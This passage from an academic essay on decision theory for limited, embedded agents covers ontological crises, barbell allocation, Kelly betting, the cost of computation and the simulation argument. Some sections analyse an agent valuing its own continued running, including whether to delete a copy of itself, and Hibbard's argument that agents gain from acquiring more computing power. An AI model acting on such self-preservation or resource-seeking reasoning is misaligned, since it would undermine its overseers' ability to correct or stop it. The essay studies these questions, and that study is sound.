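The long route is worth 0 throughout, so the best choice changes from going near to staying away and back again, even though no probability has moved between known possibilities. The value of 2 comes from comparing the new outcome with old ones. If Odysseus is indifferent between arriving early for certain and an even chance of arriving late or hearing the Sirens safely, then hearing them safely must be worth 2, since 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.

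Hammond describes several triggers for enriching a decision tree. One is surprise, which killed the naive sailors, and another is advice, such as Odysseus received from the sorceress Kirke. An agent may also look for a richer tree because it dislikes where its current plan leads, or because an earlier decision has ruled out some branches and left it more time to study the rest. Hammond therefore recommends a cycle in which the agent chooses, removes the branches it can no longer reach, enriches what is left and then chooses again. Unlike Tada's model, this lets the list grow before anything has gone wrong.

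When the agent suspects that there is a branch it can't describe, it cuts the tree there and estimates the value of the missing part. If its plan is worth 10 when nothing unforeseen happens, and it assigns a 5% chance to an unforeseen outcome worth −20, the plan's expected value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. The power company choosing between two sites lacked this estimate. Chess programs can get one by playing out many random continuations, because the rules define which moves are possible, but the company has no such rules. Hammond accepts that a fully rational agent would need a justification for its estimates, which the theory does not provide.

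Hammond keeps a form of reverse Bayesianism, in which the agent's new probabilities should reduce to its old ones if it assumes that no enlivenment will occur. He answers Steele and Stefánsson by limiting the claim to trees like his, in which every branch has a positive probability, and treats their cases as showing the limits of such trees. His treatment of goals has a similar limit. It lets an agent assign a value to hearing the Sirens because the old outcomes, "late" and "early", keep their meanings, but the diamond agent's old outcomes have become unclear.

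### Goals about oneself

Suppose an agent values its own continued running at 1 and being stopped at 0. It then learns that an identical copy is running on another machine. At least four goals agree with the old one in every situation that the old model could describe:

| "I keep running" means | Both run | Only this one | Only the other | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This copy runs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
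| At least one copy runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The share of copies that run | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The number of copies that run | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If someone offers the agent a benefit worth 0.2 for deleting the other copy, it should accept on the first two readings and refuse on the last two, but its old goal doesn't determine which reading to use.

The three approaches to the diamond problem do worse here. Defining the goal over observations protected it from the discovery of the nucleus, but "my future observations" is now ambiguous, because two streams of observations continue from the same past. Matching by structure gives no reason to prefer one copy to the other. Wentworth and Lorell's test gives a clearer result, which is that a goal of preserving the character the copies share can carry over, because either copy's behaviour reveals that character. A goal of preserving this particular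 copy is not guaranteed to carry over, because the copies' behaviour doesn't reveal which is which.

A vague boundary between self and world causes trouble even when an agent has no copies. A robot whose goal is to avoid damage to itself may keep half its memories on a rented server, and its old model doesn't specify whether a fault in the server counts as damage. The boundary is also unclear over time. Demski and Garrabrant hold that an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment, and that keeping its own goals stable is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them. A successor that knows more would then have to respect the goals of an agent that described the world in the wrong terms.

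Demski and Garrabrant discuss ontological crises among the problems of embedded agents. A reader objected that a dualistic agent could face the same crisis, and the examples support this. Arbital's diamond-maker runs on a "Cartesian processor", separate from the world it acts on, and the agent with the physics of 1900 runs on a computer that nothing else in the universe can penetrate. Both can still discover that atoms have parts. Embedding therefore doesn't cause the crisis, though it makes one harder to avoid. De Blanc suggested that, before switching an agent on, programmers could translate its goal into every model it might adopt, but an agent smaller than its world cannot hold all those models. The problem with copies does depend on embedding, because it arises only when the agent finds that it is one of the things its model describes.

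## Dividing limited resources under doubt about self and world

An agent that knows its goals still has to decide how much money, fuel or time to spend on each goal. It may have to decide this without knowing everything that could go wrong, how much damage it could survive, or how many copies of it are making the same decision.

In his account of self-allocation, Darryn Reid treated every decision as a choice about how to divide limited resources, because resources committed to one course can't be used for another. He believed that self-reference makes the most profitable allocation impossible to calculate in general, so he proposed that agents first make sure they survive and seek profit only with what they can spare.

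### Covering the worst losses first

Suppose a survey drone leaves its base with 100 units of charge. Under Reid's method, it would plan as follows:

1. Decide which losses would be fatal. Reid, in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, separates decisive failure, which ends the operation, from normal failure, which the agent can afford. Running out of charge over the sea is decisive, and finding nothing is normal.
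2. Spend first on preventing decisive failure. The drone sets aside 80 units for the flight home.
3. Spend the rest on small bets that will usually fail but may occasionally pay off hugely. The other 20 units buy five detours of 4 units each.
4. Avoid anything in between, such as a fairly promising detour that would cost 40 units.
5. Look for evidence against the plan's own assumptions. The drone assumes that its reserve is adequate and watches for signs that it isn't. It assumes that each detour will find nothing and watches for signs of a discovery.

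Traders call this a barbell strategy because the weight is at the two ends. A bond trader's barbell combines short-term and long-term bonds and leaves out medium-term ones. Nassim Taleb's version, which is closer to Reid's, puts most of the money into extremely safe holdings and the rest into very risky ones. Reid thought armies already do something similar when they hold a third of their forces in reserve without knowing what they will need them for. He added that a machine's price affects how useful it is, because a commander can't risk a machine that is too expensive to lose.

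Small losses can still add up. An investor who bets a fifth of their remaining wealth every year and always loses has 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original sum left after ten years. If they instead refuse to touch the 80% left after the first loss, they keep it but have nothing more to bet. Reid left the split to the agent's judgement of what it can bear to lose.

That judgement is harder for an agent with a fixed budget. A company that can borrow freely can consider each project separately and take every one it expects to earn more than it costs. An agent that can't borrow has to compare all its projects with one another, and an unexpected budget cut can leave it unable to survive a loss it could have afforded before.

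### Surviving longer than luck allows

Reid called the ability to cope with unpredictable events *plasticity* and considered a machine autonomous only to the extent that it has this ability. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) similarly write in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* that an agent whose first action destroys it would not demonstrate autonomy.

But a machine can survive for a while by luck. A million tosses of a fair coin will usually include a run of about 20 heads. The longest run grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses (log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20), so doubling the number of tosses adds only about one more head. A machine that assumes every toss will land heads, and breaks the first time it is wrong, could last through such a run and seem to understand the coin. Reid therefore proposed that a machine has to survive longer than these runs.

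This test rules out one kind of luck but not all. If a million of these machines start at different times, about one will last for 20 tosses, so a judge who sees only the survivor needs to know how many failed. The standard is also low, since a machine that lasts for 1,000 of a million observations passes easily, even if its owner needed it for all of them. A boulder would pass too, and Reid acknowledged that he had trouble defining "surviving" in general. A long record also doesn't show that a machine could cope with a new kind of event, which was the ability Reid most wanted to measure.

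### The maximum-entropy result

Reid also cited mathematical support for barbells from Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*. They assume that investors can limit their losses but know very little else about their returns. To represent this ignorance, they use entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution is spread out. For a density f over possible returns x, it is

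h(f) = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

Geman and colleagues look for the density with the highest entropy that meets three constraints:

- P(X ≤ K) = ε, which fixes the chance of a return as bad as K or worse.
- E(X | X ≤ K) = ν₋, which fixes the average return when that happens.
- E(X) = μ, which fixes the average return overall.

The answer is two exponential curves that meet at K. Probability falls away from K at a rate that depends on K − ν₋ on the loss side and ν₊ − K on the other, where ν₊ = (μ − εν₋) / (1 − ε) is the average return when the large loss doesn't happen.

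Suppose an investor accepts a 5% chance of losing at least 10%, with an average loss of 15% in those cases, and expects to gain 5% overall. Then ν₊, the average return in the other 95% of cases, is about 6.05%. The chance of losing more than 20% is 0.05 × e^(−10/5), or about 0.7%. The chance of gaining more than 20% is 0.95 × e^(−30/16.05), or about 15%. Geman and colleagues call the result a barbell because the investor tightly controls the losses but leaves the gains highly uncertain.

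If the investor had assumed a normal distribution, the two limits on losses would have determined the whole distribution, with an average return of 9.7% and a standard deviation of 12%. If the average loss in the bad cases were 12% instead of 15%, the overall average would have to be a loss of about 2%. Geman and colleagues conclude that limits on losses can matter more than the choice of individual investments. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats this conclusion.

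The result supports Reid less than it seems to. Geman and colleagues describe the barbell as the optimal solution, but they assume the limits on losses from the start. Their calculation shows what an investor should expect once the limits are in place, not that adopting them is wise. The investor also has to know the average return or something like it. Without this third constraint, entropy has no maximum, because spreading the gains over a wider range always increases it. The answer also depends on the choice of scale, since maximising entropy over the logarithm of returns gives a different density. Bertrand's paradox raises the same difficulty for "equally likely". An agent facing Keynesian uncertainty may have no scale at all, because it can't list the outcomes.

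### Knowing what is safe

Geman and colleagues point out that someone who holds 80% of their wealth in the *numéraire*, the unit in which they measure it, can't lose more than 20%, whichever model of returns is correct. This is because a dollar is by definition always worth a dollar. But if all prices double, the 80% will buy only what 40% used to. Similarly, insurance protects the agent only if the insurer can pay.

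Like the power company choosing between two sites, an agent that doesn't know what kinds of things can happen has no holding that is safe against all of them. It can spread its reserve over holdings that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. It can also follow Reid's advice to look for signs of failure, which it can sometimes notice without knowing the cause. For example, the drone can notice that its battery is draining too fast. This works for gradual failures but gives no warning of sudden ones.

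Another problem with Reid's order of priorities is that an agent that covers every decisive loss before taking any risk may never take one, because each new threat it imagines is a reason to add to its reserve. Reid answered that the agent should rank the dangers and choose how cautious to be, based partly on how far it trusts others to absorb its failures.

To decide what to protect, the agent also needs to know what it is. A language model that takes "I" to mean its running instance would count the end of a conversation as its own end, while one that takes "I" to mean its weights would count it as an ordinary loss. The two models should therefore protect different things, even if they agree on every other fact.

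For these reasons Reid thought that an agent needs a *theory of self*, an estimate of what it can withstand and what it can do without. He accepted that this knowledge is limited, because an agent can observe itself only from the inside. But he thought it much easier to get than knowledge of the future, because the agent is far smaller than its environment. He also thought that people manage well in an uncertain world with the self-knowledge they have.

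Reid is right about some facts, such as how much charge the drone uses in still air, which engineers can measure without forecasting the weather. But the charge it needs to get home also depends on the wind, so its failure point is partly a fact about the world. Suppose the charge needed is normally distributed with a mean of 70 units and a standard deviation of 5. A reserve of 80 will then be too small on about 2.3% of flights. A reserve of 85 cuts this to 0.13% but leaves only enough charge for three detours. To choose between these reserves, the drone needs the kind of probabilities that Reid wanted to do without.

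An agent can't safely discover its fatal limits by trial and error either. If a drone is lost because 75 units were too few, it can't use that information, so other drones have to learn from its loss. This supports Reid's view that autonomous problem-solving must be social. It is even harder for an agent to know its own future choices. For example, people who buy gym memberships often overestimate how much they will go.

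### Betting when the odds are known

An agent that knows the odds can calculate how much to risk. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a stake grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%. If players stake everything in every round, their average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the typical player loses as often as they win, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with 100 dollars have about 13,150 dollars on average, but the typical player has 52 cents and only about 14% are ahead. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts. The physicist Ole Peters has used this bet to argue that economists pay too much attention to averages over possible outcomes, since each person lives through only one history.

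In 1956, John Kelly proposed staking the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If f is the fraction, the typical growth rate for this bet is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

which is highest when 0.5 / (1 + 0.5f) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4f), so f is 25%.

| Stake each round | Growth of the average per round | Typical growth per round | Typical result of 100 dollars after 100 rounds |
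|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 149 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | 0.52 |

An agent that follows Kelly's rule here keeps 75% in cash and risks 25%, which looks a little like a barbell strategy. But it bases these proportions on the odds, while Reid's agent bases them on what it can bear to lose. Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule doesn't suit everyone. For example, someone who cares only about average wealth should stake everything.

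Geman and colleagues note that Kelly's rule requires the agent to know the worst possible loss and something precise about future returns, such as their average. Small errors can greatly reduce growth. If the chance of winning is p, the Kelly stake for this bet is 4.5p − 2. An agent that wrongly thinks p is 0.55 will stake 47.5%, and its typical growth will fall from 0.62% a round to 0.12%. If it thinks p is 0.6, it will stake 70% and typically lose 1.4% a round. Such mistakes are easy to make, because even after 100 rounds an estimate of p has a standard error of five percentage points.

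An agent that knows only that p is between 0.45 and 0.55 could assume the worst case, 0.45, and stake 2.5% of its wealth. If the coin is fair, its wealth will grow by only 0.12% a round, the same as the overconfident agent's, but with much smaller swings. If p might be below 4/9, this cautious agent won't bet at all. An agent that can't list the possible payoffs can't use the rule, but it can still decide how much to put at risk.

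### The cost of thinking

Thinking uses up resources too, since the drone drains its battery while it plans a route. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed around 1990 that an agent should treat each computation as an act with a value of its own:

value of computation = expected utility of the act chosen after computing − expected utility of the act it would choose now − cost of computing

Suppose route A is worth 10. Route B is worth 16 if a bridge is open and 6 if it is closed, and the bridge has a 30% chance of being open. B is worth 9 on average, so without further analysis the drone takes A. If it first analyses its photographs to find out whether the bridge is open, the expected value rises to 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.8. The analysis is worth doing if it reduces that value by less than 1.8. If B could never be worth more than 10, the analysis would be useless, because no result would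 change the drone's choice.

An agent that considers one computation at a time may stop too soon. Suppose route B crosses two bridges, each with an even chance of being open, and is worth 13 if both are open and 6 otherwise, while the alternative route is worth 10. Finding the first bridge open would raise B's value only to 9.5, still below 10, so checking one bridge seems pointless. But checking both has an expected gain of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

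Working out the value of a computation also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. Russell and Wefald stopped this regress by having programs use quick estimates without first calculating whether the estimates were worth making. In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian suggested that designers instead look for whichever program performs best on a given machine in a given range of environments. That program might follow a fixed rule about how long to compute. This leaves the deliberating to the designer, who must know the range of environments.

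Psychologists have used the same idea to explain why people often think so little, an approach that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths called *resource-rational analysis* in a 2020 survey. Suppose each look at the evidence takes a minute and points to the better of two options 70% of the time, and carrying out a choice takes four minutes. Someone who guesses makes 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 correct choices a minute. Taking one look raises this to 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, but taking three looks and following the majority lowers it to 0.784 / 7 = 0.112. A quick decision that looks careless may therefore be the best use of time. In 2024, Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues applied the idea to language models by training them with a reward that penalised unnecessary reasoning. The models wrote 20% to 37% less with about the same accuracy.

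These methods can't put a value on thinking that might turn up a new possibility, because they require probabilities for what the agent will find. They also take the agent's computing power as fixed. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argued that an agent that understands its own limits will try to change them. A limited agent can only approximate the best action. More computing power would improve its approximations, so it has a reason to acquire more, whatever its goal.

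An agent considering an upgrade can't simulate what it would work out with computing power it doesn't have. Hibbard proposed that it learn from its own history how its actions have affected the value it achieves, and use this self-model to judge the upgrade. In chess, for example, the relationship between a program's search depth and its rating can be used to predict how well an improved version will play.

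Hibbard also ran simulations in which two programs repeatedly played matching pennies and used tables of past moves to predict each other. The winner's table grew and the loser's shrank. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered, although more frequent random moves made the contest stable.

The argument depends on what an agent would gain from more computing power. An agent with an easy task, or one that needs a lot of resources for each upgrade, will stop when the next upgrade would add too little to justify the resources. Reid's order of priorities could make the agent less likely to stop, because the agent might treat every upgrade as protection against a threat it hasn't yet thought of.

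### Budgets for agents with copies

The best way to divide a budget can also depend on how many copies of the agent there are. The best-known reason to think that people have copies is the simulation argument. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate people like us in detail, almost none of the survivors choose to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated ourselves.

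*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at about 20%. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but denies that finding many simulations must make this more likely. Harris, in *Summary*, a short guide to Thomas's paper, points out that Bostrom's argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people.

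In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik argues that the possibility that we live in a simulation weakens the case for altruists to focus on the far future. An altruist might spend money on reducing the suffering of wild animals now, or on persuading people that future civilisations should not simulate suffering animals. The second project may affect vastly more lives, but only if the future is long. Most simulations would probably be short, because a short one takes much less computing power.

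Suppose one lasting original and N short-lived copies all follow the same policy. Near-term spending does 1 unit of good in each of their worlds, for a total of N + 1. Long-term spending does L units of good, but only in the original's world, so it is better only if L is greater than N + 1. An agent that considers only its own spending reaches the same answer if it assigns a probability of 1 / (N + 1) to being the original, because it then compares 1 unit of good with an expected L / (N + 1).

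The two methods can disagree if N is unknown. Suppose there is a 90% chance of no copies and a 10% chance of 1,000.

| Reasoning | Value of near-term spending | Value of long-term spending | Long term wins if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all copies | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001 = 101 | L | 101 |
| Causal rule with generalised thirding | 1 | L / 101 | 101 |
| Causal rule, still 90% confident that there are no copies | 1 | about 0.9L | about 1.1 |

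The last agent makes the same mistake as a Sleeping Beauty who follows the causal rule with a credence of 1/2 in heads, because it never counts the extra copies. For the other two agents, even a small chance of many copies makes a large difference. Tomasik therefore thinks the argument matters even to people who consider themselves unlikely to be simulated.

Tomasik's estimates favor working on the far future over the near term. Let M be the amount of experience in the far future, in units of the amount on Earth over the next century or two. Tomasik guesses that future experience will matter 10,000 times as much per unit, mainly because some of it may be extremely intense, but that it is 1,000 times as hard to influence, partly because later generations may undo what people do now. The value of working on the far future, L, is then 10,000 × M / 1,000 = 10M. If a millionth of future experience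 is in simulations of worlds like ours, the value of working on the near term, N, is M / 1,000,000, and L is about ten million times as large as N.

This is still far below the factor of 10³⁰ that some people have suggested. It doesn't depend on M, because a bigger future has more to influence but also contains more simulations. But the result depends heavily on the guesses. If future experience mattered no more per unit than ours and were a billion times as hard to influence, near-term work would be 1,000 times as important as work on the far future.

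One objection is that the simulations might last a long time, in which case long-term spending would do some good in them too. Tomasik replies that long simulations would probably contain shorter ones of their own. Another objection is that a simulation might include only one detailed person, so efforts to help others would help nobody. Simulating one person might take billions of times less computation than simulating everyone, so there could be a great many of these simulations. Tomasik doubts that many civilisations would simulate the same person alone so often, but this is another guess. If he is wrong, near-term spending is worth much less than 1 to the typical copy.

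Another objection is that a thousand identical rescues may matter no more than one. Tomasik replies with Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe every possible experience probably already occurs somewhere, so if duplicates didn't count, preventing pain would do no good. The policy calculation also doesn't help people who care only about their own future, since they still face Dr Evil's question of which copy they are.

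Copies also create a conflict with Reid's rule. Suppose the original needs a reserve to survive a later disaster, and its survival is worth 500. The 1,000 short-lived copies will end before the disaster comes. Reid's rule gives the reserve priority because losing the original would be a decisive failure. But if the original and the copies all follow one policy, spending the reserve now is worth 1,001, while keeping it is worth only 500.
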